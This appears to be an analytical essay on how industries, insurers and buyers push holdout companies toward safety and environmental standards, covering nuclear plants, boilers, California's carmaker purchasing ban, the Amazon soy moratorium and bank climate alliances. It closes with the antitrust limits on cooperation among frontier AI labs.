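Nuclear companies are more exposed to one another's mistakes than saw makers such as Ryobi and Bosch, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that operated an American nuclear plant joined. They gave INPO the authority to put pressure on individual members, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator.

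About every two years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team that includes experts from other companies to each plant. The team watches the control room and maintenance crews, and INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades or its reports, which makes it easier for staff to speak openly. But it discusses the results at a yearly meeting of chief executives, so one whose plant is badly run has to face the people whose businesses it endangers.

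Insurance also gives nuclear power companies a financial reason to meet safety standards. They jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. It requires them to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and charges less for plants with better INPO grades.

All this failed for years at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" and described the problems as longstanding, according to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant* by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The company did not fix them. In 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the NRC did not charge a violation. The NRC shut down the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

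In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's leaders a harsh letter that blamed top management and called for major changes. The company's president resigned soon afterward, its chairman retired early, and the plant restarted in 1989.

The order of events suggests that INPO depended heavily on the regulator. It had found the problems more than two years before the shutdown, but Philadelphia Electric could ignore INPO while the plant was making money. Once the NRC had closed the plant, the company needed permission to reopen and found it much harder to keep managers whom the industry's own inspectors had condemned. INPO still made its own contribution by identifying a general decline before the NRC acted.

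The industry's record improved greatly over the following decades. In the early 1980s a typical American plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year, and by 2010 many had none. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules, and companies earned more when their plants ran reliably. But neither organization noticed the corrosion that had eaten a large hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, until workers found it in 2002.

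Nuclear companies also had an advantage that AI labs lack. In the 1980s most of them sold electricity in separate territories, so they could share their mistakes without helping a competitor. More recently, Jeff Place said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that INPO had had little communication with some new reactor developers, many of them working on very small reactors.

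### How insurers made private standards hard to avoid

Steam boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century. In 1865 an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people. The following year businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which insured factory boilers and sent inspectors. An owner who ignored the inspectors risked losing the insurance. The insurer had to pay if a boiler exploded, so it had a reason to inspect carefully. It also drew up specifications for new boilers, which manufacturers could follow to make their products easier to insure.

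A factory could still operate without insurance, so this system could not reach every owner. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts adopted boiler rules in 1907, and Ohio followed in 1911. Manufacturers then faced requirements that differed by state, which gave them a reason to want a common standard. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published one in 1915, and states gradually made it law.

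Fire insurers did something similar for electrical equipment. Before the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, they worried about its huge display of electric lights and sent William Merrill, a young engineer, to inspect the wiring. In 1894 Merrill opened a small laboratory with insurers' money. The laboratory became UL, which later worked on the table-saw standard.

Underwriters Laboratories tested products such as wires and fuses and listed the ones that passed. An insurer could charge more to insure a building with unlisted equipment, or refuse to cover it. Builders and shopkeepers therefore had a reason to choose listed products, and a manufacturer that skipped the test could lose sales even where no law required it. Insurers and the electrical industry also supported a national wiring code, first published in 1897, which many cities then wrote into their own rules.

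UL had far less success with saws, even though it had a test for the saw brake. A fire insurer can insist on safer wiring because it pays for the fire and decides whether to insure the building. But the insurer that pays for a severed finger usually has no say in which saw the victim bought. To change the saw standard, UL also needed enough votes from a committee that toolmakers strongly influenced.

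### Why pressure worked on some laggards

Publicity worked best on companies that had already promised something measurable. IIHS could publish how far General Motors was from the 95% target the company had accepted. In 2001 the head of CPSC gave SawStop a safety award, and thousands of people watched its device stop a blade on a hot dog, but the toolmakers had made no measurable promise, so the public still had no figure for judging Ryobi or Bosch.

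A shared reputation puts less pressure on companies when no one can act on it. Nuclear executives cared about one another's plants partly because the NRC could close them. Responsible Care had no such regulator behind it, and a shared bad reputation did not make its members clean up faster than other chemical companies.

Liability pushes a company toward safer designs when the company expects to pay for most of the harm it causes. When victims recover only a little, liability can instead encourage companies to hold out together, because the first to adopt a safer design gives people harmed by the others' products a stronger case.

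Insurers had the steadiest influence because they lost money when the standard failed. But they could only press people who needed their insurance, and only state law reached the factories that went without. An insurer would have the same limit with an AI lab that could operate without a policy. Large buyers can sometimes influence an industry where insurers cannot, as the US government did in the 1980s when it ordered cars with airbags.

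## Can buyers move a holdout by refusing to buy from it?

In the early 1980s, American carmakers knew how to build airbags but sold almost no cars with them. General Motors (GM) had sold about 10,000 such cars in the mid-1970s and then stopped. The General Services Administration, which buys cars for federal agencies, ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with a driver's airbag for the 1985 model year. The order was small for Ford, but it guaranteed sales of a feature few private customers were asking for. Ford later offered the airbag to other fleets and to the public.

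The federal purchase was only one reason airbags became standard. In 1984 the Department of Transportation told carmakers to phase in automatic crash protection, either airbags or seat belts that fasten themselves. Chrysler made driver's airbags standard in its American-built cars by 1990, and in 1991 Congress required airbags in new cars. The purchase probably helped airbags compete with the cheaper belts, because it put thousands of airbags on the road, where people could see whether they worked.

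### How a purchasing rule puts pressure on a seller

A procurement preference can reduce a holdout's sales. It can also give other buyers a rule to copy and create steady work for the assessors and parts makers that a supplier needs in order to comply.

Suppose a company has $10 billion in revenue and would have to spend $100 million a year to meet a standard. A government that provides 2% of its revenue stops buying from it. If the company earns 30 cents of profit on each dollar of those sales, it loses $60 million a year, so it is still better off holding out.

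Now suppose other buyers, who provide another 3% of the company's revenue, copy the government's rule. The loss rises to $150 million, so the company does better by complying. Copying the rule takes little work, because the government has already written the requirement and someone has already checked which suppliers meet it. A small buyer that others copy can therefore put more pressure on a company than a large buyer acting alone.

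Even if nobody copies the rule, it may work by making compliance cheaper. When the government buys regularly, more assessors enter the market and parts makers produce in larger volumes. If this cuts the company's cost of complying from $100 million to $50 million, the government's original 2% is enough to justify complying. The lower cost also helps companies that never sell to the government.

These sums assume that the company can't sell the same goods to someone else. They also leave out a reason for the company to resist, which is that giving in to one customer may encourage others to make demands.

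### Apple's short withdrawal from EPEAT

EPEAT is a registry of electronic products that meet an environmental standard. In 2012 it covered computers and monitors and had three tiers. A product earned bronze by meeting all the required criteria, silver by also meeting half of the optional ones, and gold by meeting three-quarters of them. A 2007 executive order required at least 95% of the computers and monitors that federal agencies bought to be on the registry.

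In June 2012 Apple withdrew all 39 of its registered products from EPEAT. EPEAT's chief executive, Robert Frisbee, told The Wall Street Journal that Apple had said its design direction no longer fitted the requirements. Apple had just released a thin MacBook Pro with its battery glued to the case, which made the laptop harder to take apart for recycling.

San Francisco officials responded in July by announcing that city agencies would stop buying Macs. The city had spent only about $45,000 on Apple products in 2010, roughly Apple's revenue every nine seconds in 2012. But on July 13, within days of the city's announcement, Apple's head of hardware engineering, Bob Mansfield, called the withdrawal a "mistake", and Apple put the products back on the registry.

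San Francisco's purchases can't explain the reversal. The federal rule put more money at risk, and many universities and large companies, including Ford and the bank HSBC, also used EPEAT when they chose computers. But Macs brought in only about 15% of Apple's revenue, and the registry didn't cover iPhones or iPads. Mansfield said Apple had heard from many disappointed customers. The city's announcement probably mattered because it showed Apple's other customers and the newspapers what the withdrawal would mean in practice.

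Apple also didn't have to change its new MacBook Pro to return. Manufacturers rated their own products and EPEAT checked them afterward, so Apple could list the laptop as gold itself. Critics, including Kyle Wiens of the repair company iFixit, objected that a laptop with a glued-in battery shouldn't qualify. EPEAT investigated several thin laptops from Apple and other makers, and decided in October that they all met the standard. It accepted any tool the public could buy as a "commonly available" tool for taking a laptop apart, and it counted a port for extra equipment as a way to upgrade the laptop.

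Those readings may be defensible, since the criteria were vague and applied to every manufacturer. But the buyers brought Apple back to the registry without getting it to change the design that caused the dispute. EPEAT also had a reason to be lenient, because a registry without Apple would have been less useful to buyers.

### Whether private builders copy a city's purchases

*Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) is the best evidence that a purchasing rule can spread a standard to people who sell nothing to the government. It studies California cities that required LEED or similar certification for their own new buildings. The rules did not apply to private developers, so they could increase private LEED projects only indirectly.

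A city whose residents care about the environment is more likely both to adopt such a rule and to attract developers of green buildings, so comparing these cities with the rest of the state would be misleading. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched each city that had a rule with cities of similar size, income and environmental attitudes that had none, and followed both groups over several years.

Private developers registered substantially more LEED projects in the cities with a purchasing rule than in the matched cities. The increase was large in percentage terms, but private LEED projects were still rare in most of California. More local architects, engineers and other building professionals also earned LEED accreditation. A city that orders a certified library gives local architects a reason to take the exam, and they can then offer the same service to private developers at little extra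 cost.

Matching can't rule out every hidden difference between cities, so Simcoe and Toffel also used instrumental variables, a method that relies on changes in the purchasing rules or the supply of professionals that are unrelated to local developers' preferences. The results again pointed to a spillover. But they counted certificates rather than energy savings, which a LEED grade predicts poorly.

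No developer in these cities had taken a public stand against LEED. Many had probably never considered building to the standard, or had no local expert to hire. A company that has decided to fight a standard is harder to move, and California's dispute with the carmakers is the best-documented example.

### California signs up four carmakers

The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, lets California set stricter vehicle rules than the rest of the country if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants it a waiver. Other states can then adopt California's rules. In 2019 the first Trump administration was preparing to freeze federal limits on cars' greenhouse gas emissions at their 2020 level and to take away California's power to set its own limits.

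In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to reduce the emissions of the new cars they sold nationwide by 3.7% a year for five years, according to the California Air Resources Board's *California and major automakers reach groundbreaking framework agreement on clean emission standards*. The earlier federal standard had required 4.7% a year for four years, so they would reach about the same level one year later. California agreed to accept these reductions as compliance with its own rules.

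The deal resembled the actors' interim agreements, except that California offered companies a gentler schedule instead of insisting on its full demands.

The federal government soon made joining the deal look risky. CarSifu's *California to stop buying GM, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler vehicles* reported that the Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry into the deal in August and sent subpoenas to all four companies in October. The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action, but by then other carmakers had seen that promising to cut pollution could lead to a federal investigation.

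Also in October, GM, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler joined the administration's side in the lawsuit over California's authority, according to Axios' *California won't buy from automakers who side with Trump on emissions* (2019).

### The purchasing ban

On November 15, 2019, California announced that from January 1, 2020, its agencies would buy only from carmakers that recognized its authority. Governor Gavin Newsom said the others would be "on the losing end of California's buying power." The state also stopped buying gasoline-only sedans, whoever made them, except for some public safety vehicles.

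The ban was less strict than the announcement suggested. The California Department of General Services' *Vehicle Manufacturer Purchasing Restrictions* (2019) gave first priority to carmakers that recognized the state's authority and committed to reducing emissions, and second priority to all others. An agency that wanted a second-priority vehicle had to show, among other things, that doing without it would severely disrupt the agency's work and that the purchase couldn't wait. The department's director had to approve each exception. Vehicles with special performance requirements for public safety were exempt.

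The rule excluded vehicles by manufacturer, regardless of model. It kept agencies from buying the Chevrolet Bolt, an electric car made by GM, as Reyes (2019) pointed out in *California Will Stop Purchasing Vehicles From FCA, GM, Toyota*. A gasoline-powered Ford pickup could still qualify.

California had bought $58.6 million worth of GM vehicles between 2016 and 2018, or nearly $20 million a year. GM's revenue in 2018 was about $147 billion, so roughly one dollar in every 7,500 came from the state. Among the early adopters, Ford could hope to pick up GM's lost orders, but BMW and Volkswagen had little to gain from the ban. Over the same three years, CarSifu reported, the state had spent $69.2 million on Ford vehicles, $565,000 on Hondas and nothing on cars from BMW or Volkswagen.

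In August 2020 California turned the deal into individual contracts, with Volvo as a fifth member. By then the federal government had replaced its proposed freeze with a requirement to improve by about 1.5% a year, less than half of what the five had promised. CalMatters reported that the signers also agreed not to fight the state in court and to oppose any challenge from their trade associations. If the state later offered another company better terms, the signers could renegotiate. That clause reassured them that a holdout would not get a better deal by waiting.

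### The holdouts come around

None of the three big holdouts changed sides during the first ten months of the ban. Then Joe Biden won the presidential election in November 2020, and GM dropped its support for the lawsuit within three weeks. Toyota withdrew in February 2021, after Biden took office, and so did Fiat Chrysler, which was by then part of Stellantis.

In January 2022, GM wrote to Newsom that it recognized California's authority and was "committed to complying with California's regulations" (Shepardson, 2022, *GM recognizes California's authority to set vehicle emissions rules*). GM noted that this would let it sell to the state again. Leaving the lawsuit had not been enough to make a company eligible for state orders. The EPA had been moving to restore California's authority since April 2021, and it did so in March 2022.

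In August 2022, Toyota recognized California's authority to set vehicle emissions standards, according to Government Fleet's *Toyota Aligns with CARB on Vehicle Emissions Standards Authority* (2022). When the magazine asked Stellantis whether it did too, the company said only that its plans for electric cars aligned with the state's goals.

Stellantis held out until 2024, then signed a contract that went further than the earlier ones. Reynolds (2025), in *Six Automakers Still Bound By California Emission Laws*, explains that the company accepted the same 3.7% yearly cuts, plus targets for selling zero-emission vehicles in California in the 2026 and 2027 model years. It also agreed to negotiate further targets through 2030. Stellantis can ask for changes if these obligations put it at a disadvantage to its competitors.

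### Why GM and Toyota are off the list again

The California Department of General Services' *Vehicle Manufacturer Purchasing Restrictions*, as they stood in June 2026, list Ford, Stellantis and Hyundai among the eligible carmakers but not GM or Toyota. GM and Toyota models were in the approved column of the department's *Vehicle Categories Subject to CARB OEM Purchasing Policy* (2024), from March of that year, and of a later undated version. They were no longer in that column in the department's *Vehicles Subject to CARB OEM Policy August 2025* (2025), so the state had removed them by then.

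The politics of that spring and summer may explain why. Donald Trump had returned to office, and Congress was considering canceling California's waivers. GM lobbied for cancellation and in May emailed thousands of its white-collar employees, urging them to ask their senators to vote for it, according to Trellis. Toyota and Stellantis supported a related bill, which did not advance. Congress voted to block the California rules, and Trump signed the measure on June 12.

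Newsom responded the same day with *Executive Order N-27-25* (California Governor's Office, 2025). He ordered the air board to list the carmakers that still followed California's latest rules, whatever their status under federal law, and the purchasing department to update its own list to match. Newsom later said GM and its chief executive, Mary Barra, had "sold us out," according to *California Won’t Replace Expiring $7,500 Federal EV Tax Credit* (Insurance Journal, 2025).

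The obvious explanation is that a company lobbying to end California's authority no longer recognized that authority, so it failed the condition for state orders. This fits GM well but Toyota less well, because Stellantis supported the same bill and stayed on the list. Stellantis may have stayed because it had a contract with the state, while Toyota had only made a statement.

Failure to meet the emission rules is a less likely reason, judging by the California Air Resources Board's list of leading carmakers, *Drive Forward Leaders*. To qualify, a company must voluntarily certify at least 90% of its California cars for the 2026 model year to the state's newest standards. In March 2026 the list included GM and Toyota but not Ford or Stellantis.

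| Carmaker | Emissions contract with California | Purchasing list, June 2026 | Air board's list, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW, Honda, Volkswagen, Volvo | Since 2020 | Yes | Yes |
| Ford | Since 2020 | Yes | No |
| Stellantis | Since 2024 | Yes | No |
| Hyundai | No | Yes | Yes |
| GM | No | No | Yes |
| Toyota | No | No | Yes |

The air board published its list in support of Newsom's order, which was supposed to align state purchasing with such lists. Months later, the air board's list and the state's purchasing list still contradicted each other. A carmaker that wants to regain California's approval can't easily tell whether it should certify cleaner cars, sign a contract or stop lobbying. The conflict also makes the purchasing list less useful to a city or company that might want to copy it.

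### The ban or the president?

Judging by the dates, the change of president seems to have mattered more than the ban. GM changed sides more than ten months after the ban took effect but less than three weeks after the election. When the presidency changed hands again, GM lobbied against California even though it was eligible for state orders and could expect to lose them.

California also had much greater influence as a regulator than as a customer. CalMatters reported in 2020 that thirteen other states followed California's tailpipe rules, and that these states accounted for more than a third of US new car sales. With Biden's EPA restoring the waiver, GM would have to meet California's rules in all those markets, even if the state government bought none of its cars.

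The ban may still explain why GM recognized the state's authority in writing more than a year after leaving the lawsuit. By January 2022 it had little to gain from withholding recognition, so even $20 million a year in sales could have been enough to persuade it. The election explains Stellantis's decision less well, because Stellantis held out for more than three years after Biden took office. The ban may have contributed, but Stellantis also had to comply with the restored rules and could negotiate its own schedule.

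The contracts lasted better than the letters. Reynolds reports that in August 2025 six carmakers still had to reduce their emissions by 3.7% a year through the 2026 model year, and that state officials said the agreements remained enforceable. Analysts thought the cost was probably limited, because the companies had already designed most of the cars and could meet the targets largely by selling more hybrids and efficient models. A contract for much deeper cuts might have been harder to maintain.

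The fight over California's authority has continued. *Vehicle emissions fight score update* (Dow, 2026) reports that, in the latest development, a court in Washington, D.C., blocked another attempt by the EPA and Republicans in Congress to override the state's clean-air standards.

### When buying power fails

San Francisco and California both bought too little from the companies they threatened for the lost sales to matter much. San Francisco succeeded anyway because Apple cared about its other customers and could return to EPEAT without redesigning anything. GM, by contrast, hoped in 2020 that the lawsuit would free it from California's rules across more than a third of the American market, which would be worth more to it than any state order for patrol cars or pickups.

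**Waivers** weaken a rule more when agencies can get them easily. California's written conditions are strict, and a department has to justify each excluded car it wants. But a separate exemption for special public safety vehicles lets an excluded carmaker keep some of its state business. The federal EPEAT rule also let agencies buy up to 5% of their computers from outside the registry. For a company with a small share of federal computer sales, that 5% could have covered a good part of its business.

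**A buyer without a substitute** has little leverage over a holdout. In California's August 2025 table, every gasoline-powered pickup in the smallest size class came from Toyota or Chevrolet, and the only hybrid minivan was a Toyota. An agency could choose a small hybrid pickup from Ford or a plug-in minivan from Chrysler, if one suited the job. Otherwise it had to request an exemption or go without. The ban also covered electric models such as the Chevrolet Equinox EV and the Toyota bZ4X, so the state had fewer electric cars to choose from while it was trying to electrify its fleet.

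**The law** can limit public buyers too. California describes itself as a "market participant," meaning that it is buying for its own use rather than regulating, and American courts give states more freedom in that role. But in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down Wisconsin's refusal to buy from companies that had repeatedly violated federal labor law, because the state was using its purchases to punish conduct that federal law already governed. A rule against buying from companies that dispute the state's legal authority is more open to this objection than a rule that agencies must buy low-emission cars, which is fairly safe from it.

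**A buyer can also change its mind**, and the companies that complied early then lose out. In 2024 Newsom promised that California would step in if Trump ended the $7,500 federal tax credit for electric cars. The California Air Resources Board's *Report to the Governor in Response to Executive Order on ZEV Deployment* (2025) recommended in August that the state do so if it had the money. Rivian, Hyundai and Volkswagen, all on the approved purchasing list, were among the companies asking for a $5,000 state incentive. In September, facing a budget deficit, Newsom declined to replace the credit. The state was still refusing to buy from GM, but it had withdrawn a promise that was worth far more than that boycott to the carmakers that had sided with it.

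## What makes a working coalition fall apart?

California bought too few cars to hurt GM. The traders who buy soybeans from farms in the Brazilian Amazon had much more power over their suppliers, because together they handled about 90% of the crop. For nearly twenty years they kept an agreement to refuse soy from newly cleared land, and deforestation fell, but they gave the agreement up in early 2026.

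### How the soy moratorium worked

In May 2006 the campaign group Greenpeace published a report linking three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the clearing of Amazon forest. Two months later, Brazil's associations of soy processors and grain exporters announced that for two years their members would not buy soy from newly deforested land in the Amazon. They kept renewing this Amazon Soy Moratorium and extended it indefinitely in 2016. In its final form it covered land cleared after July 2008.

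A working group of traders, environmental organizations and government agencies compared satellite maps of soy fields with official maps of deforestation. Each year it listed the farms that had broken the rule. Every trader used the same list, so a farmer on it couldn't simply look for a more lenient buyer.

Deforestation was already falling before 2006, partly because the government was enforcing its own laws better. *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) used two comparisons to isolate the moratorium's effect. Within the Amazon, annual deforestation fell by 0.98 percentage points more on land suitable for soy than on other land. In the Cerrado, a neighboring savanna that the moratorium didn't cover, it also fell by 0.42 points more on land suitable for soy. Combining the two comparisons, the paper estimated that the moratorium cut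 annual deforestation by 0.66 points, or 35%. Over ten years, that saved about 18,000 square kilometers of forest, with a margin of error of 9,000.

In the state of Mato Grosso, the moratorium had no measurable effect where the working group didn't monitor and farmers hadn't entered their land in a public register. The largest drop came where the group monitored and farmers had registered. Registration had no effect where the moratorium didn't apply, so the traders' threat and the state's records seem to have worked only together.

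A second study, summarized by the food-research platform TABLE, estimated that the moratorium reduced direct clearing for soy by 57% between 2006 and 2015. Seven companies had made similar promises for the Cerrado, but none appeared to have fully kept them. An analysis by a Brazilian competition institute, which farm groups filed with the Supreme Court, disputes that the moratorium reduced deforestation at all. Experts interviewed in Repórter Brasil's *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026) criticized the analysis's methods. Some of the clearing may have moved to the Cerrado, but Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, still consider the moratorium the most effective voluntary policy of its kind. Two of these researchers work for environmental groups that helped run it.

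### The tax law that emptied it

Soy farmers objected that the traders were stricter than the law. Brazil lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their property, but the moratorium barred traders from buying soy grown on any newly cleared land, even if the clearing was legal. The farmers' allies attacked the agreement in two ways.

One was antitrust law. In August 2025 Brazil's competition authority, CADE, opened a cartel case against the two associations and 30 trading companies after a complaint from the agriculture committee of the country's lower house. It ordered the working group to stop collecting and sharing commercial information and to end its audits. The companies faced fines of up to 20% of a year's turnover. In September CADE's tribunal upheld the order but postponed it to January 1, 2026. According to CADE, one commissioner argued that competitors can harm a market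 by exchanging information about suppliers and volumes even when they don't discuss prices. The moratorium could hardly work without such information, because a shared list of excluded farms is information about suppliers.

The other attack was a Mato Grosso law that denied tax incentives and public land to companies whose sourcing rules went beyond legal requirements. The Supreme Court suspended it in December 2024. In April 2025, the justice in charge of the case restored the tax clause, effective January 1, 2026, as Justice Fachin (2025) recounts in *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*.

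In November 2025 the court froze all other cases about the moratorium, including CADE's, through the order *ADI 7774 TPI / MT* (Supremo Tribunal Federal, 2025). The cartel case was therefore on hold when the tax clause took effect in January. The processors' association, Abiove, announced its withdrawal that month, though its members could stay in the moratorium individually if they gave up the tax breaks. By July the moratorium's website listed no companies, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

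In the six-lab example, a fairly small penalty can break up the coalition. With all six labs in the coalition and the pooled reward, each gets 18, and a lab that leaves gets 15. Suppose a hostile state charges each member 4. Staying now yields 14, so one lab leaves. The other five would then get 9 each by staying and 12 by leaving, so labs keep leaving until everyone gets zero, although all six would have kept 14 each if they had stayed and accepted the charge.

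On August 12, 2026, Brazil's Supreme Court upheld the state laws and also declared the moratorium constitutional (ABC News, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium*, 2026). CADE then closed its case (MLex, *Brazil’s CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling*, 2026). Traders may therefore lawfully revive the moratorium, but states may penalize them for doing so. Abiove welcomed the ruling but spoke of the moratorium in the past tense, and Mato Grosso's soy growers promised to fight any replacement. At the end of November, *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni, 2026) still described the moratorium as over.

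Rausch and colleagues expect the end of the moratorium to cause 1.4 million hectares of additional deforestation over ten years, plus or minus half that. They also found no systematic difference between farmgate prices inside and outside the area the moratorium covered. This is evidence against the claim that the traders used the agreement to underpay farmers, although CADE closed its case without testing that claim.

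Most of the traders still have their own deforestation policies. But if their rules differ, a farmer with newly cleared land can sell to the least demanding trader, and the strict traders end up buying from farms that already met their rules.

### The banks that left together

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and United Nations sponsorship. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for the most polluting industries. By late 2024 it had more than 140 members, including the six largest American banks.

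Opposition had been building for two years. In October 2022, nineteen Republican state attorneys general demanded documents from the six American banks about their membership. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee accused investors and climate groups of running a "climate cartel," and Texas reviewed whether members could keep underwriting its public bonds. The insurers' sister alliance had already lost most of its best-known members in 2023, when Munich Re and others left, citing antitrust risk.

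| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America leave |
| January 2025 | Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase leave, followed by Canada's largest banks |
| February–March 2025 | Australia's Macquarie and several Japanese banks leave |
| April 2025 | The remaining members drop the requirement to align with 1.5°C of warming |
| July–August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave, and the alliance suspends its work |
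| October 2025 | Members vote to end the membership organization |

Goldman left a month after Donald Trump's election, and the other five American banks followed before the inauguration, although no court had found that the alliance broke the law. Each departure made the next one easier, which is Heal and Kunreuther's tipping in reverse. After each one, campaigners had less reason to single out one bank, and the remaining members were more exposed to political attack.

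In April, the alliance voted to weaken its rules to keep members from leaving. HSBC and Barclays left anyway, and Triodos, a Dutch bank, left because the new rules were too weak.

The banks' climate commitments may have been achieving little by then. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used records of bank lending in 19 European countries to compare banks that had made climate commitments with banks that hadn't. The committed banks reduced lending to the industries they had targeted, but so did the others. The study could rule out an extra cut of more than 2.6% by the committed banks. Borrowers were also no more likely to set climate targets after their bank had done so. The data covered European lending, so the American banks might have behaved differently. But *Banking on Climate Chaos*, a report by campaign groups, counted $869 billion of fossil-fuel financing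 by the world's largest banks in 2024, $162 billion more than the year before.

Narrower promises seem to have worked better. Green and Vallee studied individual banks' policies against financing coal and found that coal companies borrowed less and were more likely to close facilities when their lenders adopted strict policies. A refusal to finance a new coal mine is easy to check, whereas the alliance's members chose their own targets and methods. The soy traders all followed one strict rule and used the same list, and Brazil probably lost more when they quit.

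### What competitors may agree on

Antitrust law exists because competitors who cooperate can raise prices or stop improving their products. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide customers or limit output, as illegal *per se*, meaning companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason," weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

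Courts usually judge safety standards under antitrust law's rule of reason. A common standard lets customers compare products and saves each company from inventing its own test. It can become an antitrust problem when members use it to keep another company out.

A joint refusal to deal is the bluntest way to pressure a holdout, and it can expose a coalition to an antitrust suit. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that the gas industry's testing laboratory, which its competitors influenced, had refused to approve its burner. It said gas companies then refused to supply gas for the burner. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead.

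**A biased standard** can do the same damage quietly. An executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device was vice chairman of the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code, which many states had made law. He helped draft an official letter suggesting that a rival's device was unsafe, and his company's salesmen showed it to customers. The society lost the resulting lawsuit in 1982. In another case, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against plastic conduit, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies could be liable.

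**An appeal to safety** doesn't excuse every agreement to limit competition. American engineers banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that it would lead to cheap and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true, because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good for buyers. AI labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

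### Carmakers who agreed not to be cleaner

Two cases involving carmakers show why courts distrust agreements about safeguards, even when the companies present them as cooperation.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association. The companies had been working together on smog since the 1950s and shared their patents on pollution controls without royalties. According to the government, they had also agreed that none would fit a new device before the others. It alleged that they delayed installing one simple device nationwide until the 1963 models, although they could have installed it a year earlier.

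California had passed a law requiring exhaust controls once the state certified at least two devices. The carmakers said they couldn't be ready before the 1967 models. In June 1964 the state certified four devices, all from outside suppliers, and within weeks the carmakers announced that they could equip their 1966 models after all. They settled the government's case in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing and accepted a ban on such agreements.

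The European Commission's case concerned AdBlue, a liquid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. A car with a bigger AdBlue tank can use more of the liquid and run cleaner. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group discussed tank sizes and told one another that they would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel.

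The Commission found it lawful for the companies to agree on a common filler neck for the tanks and on quality standards for the liquid, but unlawful to agree on a maximum. A safety coalition faces less legal risk if it sets only a minimum and leaves every member free to do more.

### What AI labs can do together

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies American antitrust law to frontier labs and concludes that most safety cooperation would probably survive a challenge. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Agreed pauses are the main exception, because labs that agree to stop developing a model are limiting output.

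| Joint act | Legal risk in the US | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident data and test methods | Low | Helps research, if the labs leave out prices, customers and release dates |
| Running common tests | Low | Each lab still decides what to release |
| Writing a technical standard | Low to moderate | Depends on who votes and whether rivals can meet it |
| Pausing individually | Low | There is no agreement |
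| Pausing when a shared auditor fails any lab's model | Uncertain, possibly high | One lab's result stops another's work, but an independent auditor with fixed criteria may help the defense |
| Contracting to pause together | High | Courts may treat it as a limit on output |
| Refusing together to deal with a holdout | High | It resembles a boycott |
| Pausing because a law requires it | None | The labs are obeying the law |

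Joint actions that carry little legal risk are mostly those that remain useful even if other developers don't join. Actions that would put the most pressure on a holdout, or slow a race, are riskier. However, labs can lobby together for a law, and American courts protect such lobbying even when the law would hurt the labs' competitors.

A lab might still avoid a project that carries little antitrust risk. Both the government and private companies can sue, and a company that wins normally collects three times its losses. An investigation is expensive even when it leads to no action, as with the inquiry into California's deal with four carmakers. But a lab that doesn't want to cooperate can also use legal risk as an excuse.

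The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some antitrust protection. It guarantees that a joint research venture will be judged under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the venture notifies the government. Felstead expects the act to cover shared tests but not pauses, because it excludes agreements that restrict what members sell. The act also protects standards organizations that have open, balanced procedures, but not the companies taking part in them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have to account for these limits when designing their planned standards body.

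Felstead proposes amending the act to permit pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and remain open to review. He also supports an exemption for sharing information about frontier risks, modeled on the one Congress gave companies in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute, which drafts model legislation, had written such a bill by May 2025.

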